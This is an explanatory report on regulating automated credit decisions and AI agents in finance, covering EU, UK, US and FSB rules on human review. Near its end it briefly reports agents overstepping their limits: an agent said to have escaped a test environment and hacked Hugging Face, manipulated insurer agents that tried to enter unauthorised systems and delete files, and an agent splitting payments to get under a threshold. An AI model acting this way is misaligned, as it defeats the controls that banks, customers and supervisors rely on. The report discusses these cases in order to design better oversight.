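In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a company must tell a person it has scored. An Austrian phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, reports that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and a second court asked the Court what the company now had to do.

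According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. It may help to explain how different data would have changed the result. For example, a company could tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. If she has actually lived there for nine years, she would then know that the company used incorrect data.

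A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets. A company in SCHUFA's position can therefore no longer refuse an explanation just by calling its method secret.

Explaining a decision to the applicant adds a reviewer who has information the model lacks and badly wants to find an error. The lending experiments suggest that explanations help most when reviewers have plenty of information of their own. But only people who have lost out will look for mistakes. Borrowers with wrongly high scores will not complain, and those errors are more dangerous from a bank supervisor's point of view.

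### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

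| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| When a decision counts as automated | When it rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score that a lender draws on strongly | When no person is meaningfully involved in taking it |
| Whether a lender may make one | Only under one of three exceptions | Generally yes, with safeguards, but tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity |
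| What the person can demand | An explanation, human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision | Information about the decision, human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision |

The word "meaningful" makes the main test stricter than the one the same Act sets for the intelligence services. For them, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An approval screen that nobody reads would be enough to avoid that label, but it should not be enough under the main test.

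The main test is stricter about what counts as human involvement, but a British lender without meaningful human involvement usually only has to provide the safeguards. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes this as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The charity Public Law Project objected that the change removed people's right not to have a computer make decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except for decisions that use sensitive data.

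That is a real loss, but the British approach gives lenders less reason to pay staff to sign routine decisions unread, because they can automate those decisions openly. Their reviewers can then work on the cases people contest. Whether lenders use reviewers this way will depend partly on guidance from the data protection regulator, which began consulting on a new version in March 2026. British courts could also decide that a credit bureau's score is not a decision, because the SCHUFA ruling came after Brexit and does not bind them.

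### The AI Act's duty to warn about automation bias

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes these credit systems as a major focus for the financial sector. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

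Laux and Ruschemeier believe the AI Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, automation bias. The Act does not name the opposite error, algorithm aversion. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred occasional human mistakes to a transfer of power to machines. The drawback is that a provider could comply by encouraging reviewers to reject too much of a system's advice. The Joint Research Centre's experiment found that bankers and recruiters already made too little use of good advice.

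Making people aware of automation bias reduced errors of commission in Skitka's second experiment, but not errors of omission. A reviewer who knows about the bias may therefore question a suspicious score more often, yet still miss a problem that the system didn't flag.

The duty also falls mainly on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider can design the screen and write the manual, but the lender using the system (the "deployer") decides how many files each officer must handle and whether officers are penalised for slowing down. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Articles 14 and 26 should be read together, so that a lender must address the causes it controls. This reading is plausible,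 but the Act does not state it explicitly.

The European Union has weakened the general duty on companies to train their staff in AI. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, companies must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the amendments postponed them. The duties for credit scoring and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes these as stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028.

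If a credit-scoring system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly. A lender that installs a system in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to comply. This unfortunately gives lenders a reason not to update their systems, and OFHEO's stress test failed largely because nobody updated it. Re-estimating a model on new data would probably not count as a significant design change, but adding new variables might. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to both old and new systems.

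### Capital models and supervisors' own tools

The Act does not treat the models that banks use to calculate capital requirements as high-risk. The European Central Bank (2026) confirmed this in an opinion of 13 March, but added that banks must also use these models in their lending decisions, so the models are closely tied to credit scoring, which is high-risk. Two authorities could therefore assess a bank's capital model and the related scoring model at different times and give conflicting instructions. The ECB thought that sharing information would help but would not completely solve the problem.

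The ECB also wanted to exempt simple statistical models, such as logistic regression, when banks use them for credit scoring. It argued that a person can fully explain such a model from a small, stable set of parameters. The July amendments left this exemption out, which makes sense as far as over-reliance is concerned, because people can defer to a simple score as easily as to a complicated one.

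The EU AI Act covers public authorities that use AI, including EU bodies, but its high-risk duties apply only to listed uses, which do not include ranking banks by risk or summarising inspection documents. The ECB stated in its opinion that it does not need to apply the Act when it supervises banks, but it was referring to its role in enforcing the Act, not to its own software.

Heimdall, the ECB's tool for screening proposed bank directors, is harder to classify, because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those that evaluate job candidates. The ECB decides whether a candidate can take the post, but it does not do the hiring. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, are meant to help with such questions. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft already classifies credit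 scoring as high-risk, whatever else the system does.

The table applies the two EU laws to the kinds of system that banks and supervisors use.

| System | Article 22 of the GDPR | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Credit score for a person | Yes, if the lender draws on it strongly | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Credit score for a company | No, since it protects only people | No |
| Bank's capital model | Not usually, unless the bank also uses it to decide on people's loans | No |
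| Money-laundering alert about a person | Possibly, if the bank blocks the account automatically | Not listed |
| Supervisor's risk ranking of firms | No | Not listed |

European law on human review would have done little about the failures at JPMorgan, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, because it protects individuals from unfair decisions and those failures came from bad estimates of how much money an institution could lose. It also would not protect British firms from the FCA's agents, because the firms are not individuals and the AI Act does not apply to the FCA.

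### Whether people can do what the law asks

Green also doubts laws that demand "meaningful" human review, as seven of the 41 policies did. Green drew three requirements from these policies: reviewers must have the power to override the system, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information. Green cites evidence against relying on any of the three. People often override algorithms in the wrong cases, explanations can increase their trust in wrong answers, and automation bias persists after training.

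If so, a legal duty of oversight could make matters worse by reassuring the public about a bad system. It can also shift blame onto the people doing the oversight. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A loan officer who has to sign 200 automated refusals a day could be blamed in the same way.

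The lending experiments were more encouraging than Green's conclusion. Contested decisions should also be easier to review than routine ones, because the reviewer has one file and an applicant pointing to the suspected mistake, and so depends much less on vigilance. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom do not know their rights or cannot wait for a remedy. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but they can still catch errors that routine review misses.

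Green also accepts that research could improve oversight, and sets out how an agency could show that oversight works before adopting an algorithm. The agency would test how lay people use the system, then how its own staff use it. It would publish the results and its reasons for wanting the algorithm, and could adopt it only after the public or an elected body had approved. It would then keep monitoring how staff used it. If the decision needed little discretion and the algorithm was reliable, Green would let the agency rely mostly on the algorithm.

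Green designed this process for government, and a private lender has no elected body to approve its software. A financial supervisor could approve it instead, as it already does with capital models. The supervisor should choose the test files itself, since the German evidence on capital models suggests that banks tend to produce results that suit them.

### Proving a state of mind

Laux and Ruschemeier also question how a duty about awareness of automation bias could be enforced. A provider might just put a paragraph on the bias in the manual, but they argue that this would not be enough, because Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system *effectively*, so the measures have to work. The standard of proof matters because a provider that breaches the article faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

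A single bad decision rarely proves bias, because a careful officer can also make a mistake. Proving bias usually requires many decisions and some way of knowing which were right. Repayment partly shows whether lending decisions were right, but only for applicants who received a loan. Whether decisions were fair is even harder to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system whose provider promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. If the system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, yet a reviewer might reasonably judge the process fair.

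They expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the training material, the records and the time stamps on decisions. Courts already infer states of mind from conduct, for example when they decide whether a defendant intended a crime. If an officer confirmed 300 refusals in an hour, or one every 12 seconds, a court could conclude without a psychologist's help that the officer did not read the files. But time stamps expose only the most obvious cases, because an officer can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the score.

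An experiment would provide better evidence. Suppose a lender gives 100 officers the same file, and half of them also see a score that is deliberately wrong. If 40 of the 50 officers without the score reach the right decision but only 15 of the 50 with it do, the score has misled many of them. If both groups do badly, the problem is more likely to be a lack of skill or information. Because of the cost, Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that lawmakers would require such tests for every high-risk system, but the cost would be modest for a large lender that makes thousands of decisions a week. Laux and Ruschemeier also suggest that the technical standards for the Act refer to current research on automation bias, so that the measures expected of companies can change with the evidence.

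A lender that passed this test could still break Article 22. Its officers might be well trained and alert to automation bias, but still follow the score in almost every case because it is usually right. Under the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 can apply when a lender draws strongly on the score, even if it has good reason to do so.

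## US guidance on models and AI, from 2011 to 2026

American bank regulators were first concerned that nobody inside a bank could make its modellers fix a bad model, whereas European law on human review focuses on whether the person who signs a refusal really considered it. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Fed's covering letter. In April 2026 regulators replaced it with looser guidance that leaves out generative AI and AI agents, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for those systems.

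### Effective challenge

SR 11-7 defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The inputs could be opinions as long as the output was a number, so a scorecard on which loan officers rated a company's management from one to five could count as a model.

The guidance asked banks to validate their models in three ways. Validators check whether a model's theory and data suit its purpose. While the model is in use, they check that its data still arrive correctly and compare its results with those of other models. They also back-test its forecasts against actual outcomes. Back-testing would have shown by the end of 2007 that OFHEO's model was outdated.

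The central idea of SR 11-7 was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. Challengers need enough competence to follow the modellers' arguments. They also need incentives to object, which are stronger if they work outside the team that built the model and their pay does not depend on approving it. Finally, they need influence, which comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior managers. Without it, a junior validator may prove that a trading model understates losses and still lose the argument to the head of a profitable desk. Having a review group does not guarantee effective challenge. JPMorgan's group, for example, approved the London Whale's new risk model nine months after the guidance came out.

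Effective challenge targets deference within an institution, while rules such as Article 22 of the GDPR target deference by whoever handles a case. Each can catch errors that the other misses. Suppose a credit model scores self-employed applicants slightly too low. A loan officer who sees three of them a week will find each score plausible. A validator who compares forecasts with repayments for 5,000 of them can detect the bias, and correcting the model improves later decisions. But no validator could know the personal facts about borrowers that made some overrides profitable at the Chinese lender.

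### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7. The OCC issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13 and the Fed as SR 26-2. The new guidance still covers how banks develop, test, validate, monitor and govern their models, including those they buy from vendors, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Validators should still examine a model's theory and compare its results with actual outcomes.

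The new guidance narrows the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet sums, and software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. JPMorgan's spreadsheet would still count as a model because value at risk is a statistical estimate, but many of TD Bank's monitoring scenarios probably would not, because they were fixed rules. The OCC also withdrew a 2021 statement on model risk in anti-money-laundering systems and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The law still requires banks to have money-laundering controls, but under the new guidance banks have less reason to validate simple rules as they would a model.

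The OCC expects the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks with many or complicated models may need it too. It had already relaxed its approach to banks below that size in an October 2025 package, in which it promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how widely it validated its models, as ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025) reports.

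Perhaps the biggest change is that examiners will not issue "supervisory criticism", such as a formal demand that managers fix a problem, to a bank for ignoring the guidance. SR 11-7 was not law either, but examiners did criticise banks that fell short of it. Examiners can still act if bad modelling makes a bank unsafe or breaks a law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. Banks should use their existing risk management to choose controls for these systems, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026).

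### The argument over the gap

In October 2025 the American Bankers Association (ABA), a bank trade group, told the White House that the model risk guidance predated recent technology and should reflect current practice, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). The OCC (2026) gave similar reasons in its April press release and emphasised reducing unnecessary burden and fitting model risk management to a bank's size, complexity and use of models. In a letter quoted by FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the Fed also cited 15 years of supervisory experience and advances in modelling.

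Part of this case is strong. Validating a stable scorecard every year costs a small bank money and may seldom find anything, and OFHEO's history shows how much damage rigid rules about models can do. Removing the threat of criticism is harder to defend, because validators got part of their influence from being able to warn colleagues that examiners would object. Without that threat, they have to persuade colleagues by argument alone, and the German loan data suggest how easily a bank's interest in a low estimate can prevail.

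In its letter, the ABA argued that existing rules, such as the model risk guidance, already covered nearly all the risks of banks' AI. But six months later the guidance excluded the newest kinds of AI, and examiners could no longer criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance.

American Banker's opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now resolve many concerns about AI, especially agents, on their own. It cites a finding that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth is less dramatic than it sounds because hardly anyone used generative AI in 2021. Cutover, a software vendor, makes the more useful point that each bank has to stretch a doctrine designed for quantitative models to cover its agents.

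There is a technical reason to treat generative models separately. A conventional scoring model produces the same scores each time a validator runs the same 1,000 old applications through it, but a generative model may give a different answer to the same prompt, and its supplier may change it soon afterwards. These differences make checking more necessary. Examiners did not wait for guidance and by June were already asking about AI in routine examinations, including whether tools used data without permission, according to Quartz (2026).

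### The framework for "Super Intelligence"

The OCC published its AI framework for examiners on 4 November 2026, through Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC was the first federal bank regulator to issue a supervisory framework specifically for AI, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). An executive order that President Trump signed in September made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's name for artificial intelligence. AI researchers usually reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, but the OCC's term also covers ordinary customer-service chatbots.

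The OCC (2026) groups the framework's 16 components under six pillars. The last column of the table applies each pillar to a hypothetical agent that pays a bank's suppliers.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | It may pay invoices of up to $5,000 from existing suppliers |
| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong | The bank may never recover a payment to a fraudster |
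| Control | What prevents wrong or unauthorised actions | Software blocks any new account number until an employee approves it |
| Oversight | Who monitors it and who is accountable | A named manager reviews each day's payments |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can switch the agent off and pay suppliers by hand |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | Testers send it fake invoices every month |

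The OCC suggests that banks describe an agent's limits in terms they can test. Mayer Brown points out that an action outside those limits may count as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the payment agent went over its limit to pay a genuine $6,000 invoice, nobody would lose money, but the payment would reveal a failure that could also let a fraudulent invoice through.

The OCC also recognises that a system can run without technical faults while doing the wrong thing, as Starling's sanctions screening did for years. It wants examiners to consider whether suppliers must warn a bank before changing a model, which is sensible given how heavily British firms rely on vendors' assurances.

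### Four tiers of risk

Examiners can sort a bank's uses of AI into four illustrative tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors for choosing a tier: the consequences of the decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, whether anyone can explain the output, and where the system came from. The OCC does not require a particular formula for combining these factors or assign fixed controls to each tier, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026).

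Tier 1 is for systems with at least some autonomy and a high impact on customers or finances. Tier 4 is for tools that people fully control and that expose no sensitive data. The Tier 3 example below is hypothetical. The other examples come from Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) and PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026).

| Tier | Examples |
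|---|---|
| 1 (critical) | Agents that make payments by themselves; real-time credit decisions |
| 2 (high) | AI-assisted underwriting; messages to customers that an agent initiates |
| 3 | An internal tool that summarises customers' complaints for staff |
| 4 (lowest) | Internal tools that never touch customer data |

A system's risk depends more on its consequences and autonomy than on its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Past failures support this principle. A missing code caused Commonwealth Bank's reporting failure, and a wrong setting caused Starling's screening failure.

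The principle fits poorly with the April guidance, however, under which complexity determines what counts as a model. Monitoring software like TD's could be covered by neither document. Its fixed rules are probably too simple for the April definition, and the November framework is mainly about generative and agentic AI.

Rating systems by autonomy also gives banks a reason to exaggerate the human role. An agent that decides on loans in real time belongs in Tier 1, but if an officer approves each decision, the bank can call the same agent AI-assisted underwriting and argue for Tier 2, even if the officer approves everything unread. The tiers work only if examiners check whether the officer actually reviews the decisions.

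### Who counts as a reviewer

According to National Law Review, the OCC's test for human oversight requires reviewers to have the expertise to judge the system's work, the information to do so, the authority to reject it, and the capacity to evaluate, change or halt what the system does. Approval that amounts to little more than clicking a button may not count. Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals, or monitoring that leaves too little time to step in, can undermine oversight.

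Expertise and authority resemble the competence and influence that SR 11-7 required of people who challenge models. But none of the four conditions covers incentives, which is a serious omission because the loan officers in Agarwal and Ben-David's experiment overlooked unfavourable facts once the bank paid them by volume.

At a hypothetical credit-approval desk, an AI agent assesses 480 small-business loan applications a day and recommends a decision on each. Every recommendation needs approval from one of four officers, who each spend six hours a day on files. That gives them an average of three minutes per file. A proper review takes 12 minutes: two to read the application and the agent's reasons, six to compare the stated income with bank statements, and four to read the company's accounts.

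| Condition | At the desk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Every officer spent at least five years lending without AI | Met |
| Information | The screen shows the agent's summary, but the bank statements are in another system | Partly met |
| Authority | Officers can refuse a loan or change its terms, but only head office can stop the agent | Partly met |
| Capacity | Officers have three minutes for a 12-minute job | Not met |

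The desk can properly review only 120 files a day. Reviewing all 480 would take 16 officers. Overrides make the shortage worse. If officers must spend ten minutes justifying each one in writing, a careful override takes 22 minutes. They are supposed to clear about seven files in that time, so they fall behind whenever they use their authority to disagree.

Suppose the agent gets 5% of the files wrong, or 24 a day, and that officers catch 20% of the errors when they skim and 80% when they review properly. Skimming everything catches about five errors a day. Properly reviewing 120 files chosen at random also catches about five, but it gives the bank a much better estimate of how often the agent is wrong. If the bank could pick out 120 doubtful files that contained 60% of the errors, reviewing those properly would catch 11 or 12. Four officers would probably do best to review mostly doubtful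 files, plus a small random sample.

The agent would then decide most of the other files alone, so the bank would have to put it in Tier 1. That rating makes the arrangement look worse than a desk where people approve everything, although it could catch about twice as many errors. An examiner who treated the three-minute approvals as real reviews would be rewarding the worse arrangement. The examiner needs little more than the number of files and the hours officers spend on them to avoid this mistake.

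If a person only monitors the system, the examiner should ask how much it can do before the person stops it. An agent that makes 600 payments an hour, at $5,000 each, will send $100,000 in the two minutes a monitor might need to notice a fault and stop the agent. Rate limits are among the controls the OCC suggests, and a limit of 60 payments an hour would cut that amount to $10,000 even if the monitor reacted no faster.

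### What the framework cannot do

The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown observes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. If the bank in the example kept its three-minute approvals, an examiner could not cite the framework as a rule the bank had broken, and would have to show that the desk was unsafe or breached an existing law. One such law requires American lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal, which is difficult if nobody at the bank can explain the agent's decisions.

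Banks still have reason to take the framework seriously. The law firm Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) notes that examiners may refer to it in upcoming examinations. If an examiner asks how many files reviewers handle per hour, the question might embarrass some banks into hiring more reviewers. A bank that saves as much from weak controls as TD did will probably need stronger pressure.

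The framework also covers only the banks the OCC supervises, which are national banks, federal savings associations and the federal branches of foreign banks. State supervisors have had their own AI framework since September 2026, according to Steptoe.

The framework also does not govern the OCC's own use of AI. The OCC discloses in a footnote that it prepared the document with AI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Help with drafting is near the low-risk end of the OCC's own scale, and the OCC deserves credit for disclosing it. But the footnote gives no details of the reviewer's expertise or how long the review took, so outsiders cannot apply the OCC's test to the review. Such details will matter more if examiners start using AI to choose which loan files to read, and the OCC writes in the same footnote that AI can make bank supervision more efficient.

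## International guidance on human approval of AI agents

The OCC's framework covers only the American banks that the OCC supervises. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and international standard-setters, has written guidance on AI for all kinds of financial firms in every country. The FSB published the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. Both versions recommend that a person approve an agent's riskier actions. An agent can take more actions in a day than a firm's staff can check, so the effectiveness of human approval depends largely on which actions the firm selects for it.

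### Twelve voluntary practices

The guidance consists of 12 "sound practices", which DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists in their final form. Four concern how boards and managers govern AI across the firm. The other eight concern individual systems, on topics such as data, testing, cyber security and outside suppliers. Practice 10 is human oversight, which should suit a system's importance, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability.

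The practices are voluntary, and the FSB expects small firms to use only the relevant ones. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors because they bring together what major regulators already want. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of respondents from the financial sector were already using agents, and more than half of those were still at the pilot stage, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

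In the draft, the FSB listed four misconceptions that can undermine oversight:

- AI always operates predictably in the same environment.
- The environment itself will stay predictable.
- AI nearly always produces correct output.
- Human involvement ensures effective oversight.

The last is the assumption that Green criticised in government policies on algorithms. One of the FSB's case studies shows why the third is risky. A medium-sized bank built an assistant that extracts figures from small firms' financial documents and drafts credit proposals. It cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes, and matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible fraud in every test case. But it extracted figures with only "over 80%" accuracy, so a loan officer who approved the proposal without opening the accounts could be relying on several wrong numbers.

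The FSB calls oversight meaningful if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. The OCC's test of a reviewer leaves out incentives, so the FSB's version is better on this point. The draft suggests rewarding reviewers for the quality of their decisions and assigning monitoring to staff who did not help build the system. It also suggests investigating reviewers who approve everything or override the agent very often. However, even a careful reviewer will approve almost everything from a very accurate agent, so a high approval rate alone does not show that a reviewer is careless.

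### What changed by October

The FSB strengthened its advice on AI agents in the final version, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

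The FSB said it strengthened the advice because of comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve. Policymakers had also become more worried after a series of incidents. In July, for example, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The FSB's final report includes a milder case from a large life insurer, where testers manipulated agents into trying to enter systems they had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

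The call for triggers mostly changes the emphasis, because the draft already proposed human approval for high-risk actions, and approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value. Clear triggers are still an improvement on the draft's "appropriate checkpoints", which an examiner could hardly test. With a clear trigger, an examiner can test, for example, whether an agent gets human approval before it pays a new account. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report on the final text, describes the triggers as specific conditions that depend on the risks of each application.

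The FSB replaced the advice about synthetic employees with a warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Managers usually supervise an employee less closely after a year of good work, because they can expect similar behavior the next year. An agent's record is weaker evidence of how it will behave, because its supplier may replace the underlying model overnight. The FSB adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The comparison with employees had some use, since banks also give staff individual logins and spending limits, but firms can adopt similar controls for agents without it because the draft recommended them separately.

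Changing an agent's tools can also make existing triggers for human review useless. Suppose a bank lets an agent order replacement cards without approval because the cards go to the address on file. Six months later, the bank also lets the agent update addresses. A fraudster who persuades the agent to change a customer's address and then order a replacement will receive the customer's card, because neither action triggers a review.

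### Ten thousand actions a day

At a hypothetical bank, an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, such as refunds, supplier payments and changes to customer records, and gets 100 of them wrong. Each approval takes three minutes, and each reviewer spends six hours a day on approvals. The bank ranks actions by risk and sends the riskiest to reviewers. The riskiest 5% include 40 of the wrong actions, and the riskiest 0.5% include ten.

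| Share needing approval | Approvals a day | Review time | Reviewers needed | Actions nobody reviews | Wrong actions nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 500 hours | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 500 | 25 hours | 5 | 9,500 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 2.5 hours | 1, part-time | 9,950 | 90 |

Few banks would hire 84 people to watch one agent. Those reviewers would also miss some of the 100 errors, because 99 of every 100 actions they reviewed would be fine.

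The results for the other two thresholds depend on how well the bank ranks the actions. If its ranking were no better than chance, the top 5% would contain only five of the 100 wrong actions, and nobody would review the other 95. Doubling the number of reviewers would uncover only five more. A bank in that position should improve its ranking before hiring more reviewers.

People can approve every AI output when the volume is low. One insurer in the FSB's case studies gets about 4,000 requests a month for preliminary assessments of insurance applications. AI drafts each assessment in about 45 seconds, and an underwriting team reviews it. If each review took three minutes, two people could review all the drafts.

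Thresholds based on the size of a single transaction can also miss small errors that add up. If a fault makes the agent overpay 5,000 small refunds a day by $20 each, the bank loses $100,000 a day without any refund coming near the threshold. An agent whose goal is to pay invoices quickly might also split a $12,000 payment into three of $4,000 because smaller payments go through faster, even if it has no intention of evading the rule. Triggers should therefore also cover totals, such as the amount paid to one supplier in a week.

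Stephen T, who responded to the FSB's consultation as an individual, warned that attackers could send large numbers of harmless-looking requests to the approval queue until reviewers approve them by reflex. If an attacker added 500 such requests a day to the 5% queue, the five reviewers would have half as much time for each request.

### Approving rules instead of actions

A bank can also have people approve the rules a system follows. In another of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank already had AI that monitored more than 80 million signals a day for fraud, far too many for people to check. It then built an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and proposes rules to detect them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before it takes effect.

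The agent has contributed to three-quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses were more than 20% lower in the first half of the 2026 financial year than a year earlier, though the FSB credits the agent only with helping to reduce them. The case study does not include the share of rules that the analysts reject, which would be useful evidence of whether they really review them.

Reviewing rules makes good use of people's time, because one careful hour can improve millions of later decisions. The analysts can also test a proposed rule on last month's payments and count how many honest customers it would have blocked, which is evidence nobody has when approving a single payment. But mistakenly approving a rule does more harm than a mistake on one payment, because a rule that wrongly blocks one payment in 10,000 will stop 500 in every five million. The method also suits only work that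 a firm can reduce to rules, which excludes many of the tasks that make agents attractive.

### Sampling and built-in limits

Reviewers can check a sample of the agent's actions afterwards, and the FSB's draft recommends such spot checks for generative AI. With the 5% threshold, 60 of the 9,500 unreviewed actions are wrong. One person could check a random 100 of them each day in five hours, and would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one wrong action in a day and about a 96% chance over five days. A sudden fault that affected a tenth of all actions would almost certainly show up on the first day.

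Sampling happens too late to stop an action, so it works best when the bank can reverse mistakes. A clerk can correct a customer's misspelt name the next morning, but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The bank could require approval for actions that are hard to reverse, even small ones, and sample the rest.

Limits built into the systems around an agent do not depend on anyone's attention. The FSB's draft suggests prohibiting some actions, giving an agent only the permissions it needs, and denying it direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to carry out each payment. These limits are reliable only if software other than the agent enforces them. As the life insurer's test shows, an agent told to leave files alone may still try to delete them if someone manipulates it, but it cannot succeed if its account has no permission to delete. The Hugging Face incident shows that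 even barriers outside the agent can fail, so a firm should test them as well.

Limits on what an agent may do don't catch bad decisions within those limits. An agent allowed to pay existing suppliers up to $5,000 can still pay a genuine $400 invoice twice. A separate check for duplicate invoices would stop that, but the bank has to anticipate the mistake.

### AI that monitors AI

The FSB's draft allows AI to do some of the monitoring. AI watches other systems and people respond to its alerts, an arrangement the draft calls "AI-in-the-loop". The FSB expects firms to need this more as they use more AI. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the draft also uses the term "AI as a judge" for AI that oversees the performance of other AI systems. Firms and individuals stay accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring.

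Suppose the bank adds a monitor that examines all 10,000 actions before they take effect. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong actions and 2% of the correct ones, which makes 288 alerts a day. Three reviewers could handle these and would see 90 wrong actions, whereas the 5% threshold needs five reviewers, who see only 40. About a third of the monitor's alerts would be real, so its reviewers would have more reason to stay attentive than people asked to approve every action.

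These assumed figures overstate how well the monitor works if it shares the agent's weaknesses. If both use the same model and it misreads a certain invoice format, the agent will pay the wrong amount and the monitor will miss the error. The bank would see fewer alerts and might conclude that the agent had improved. A monitor from another supplier would help, although two models trained on similar data can still make similar mistakes.

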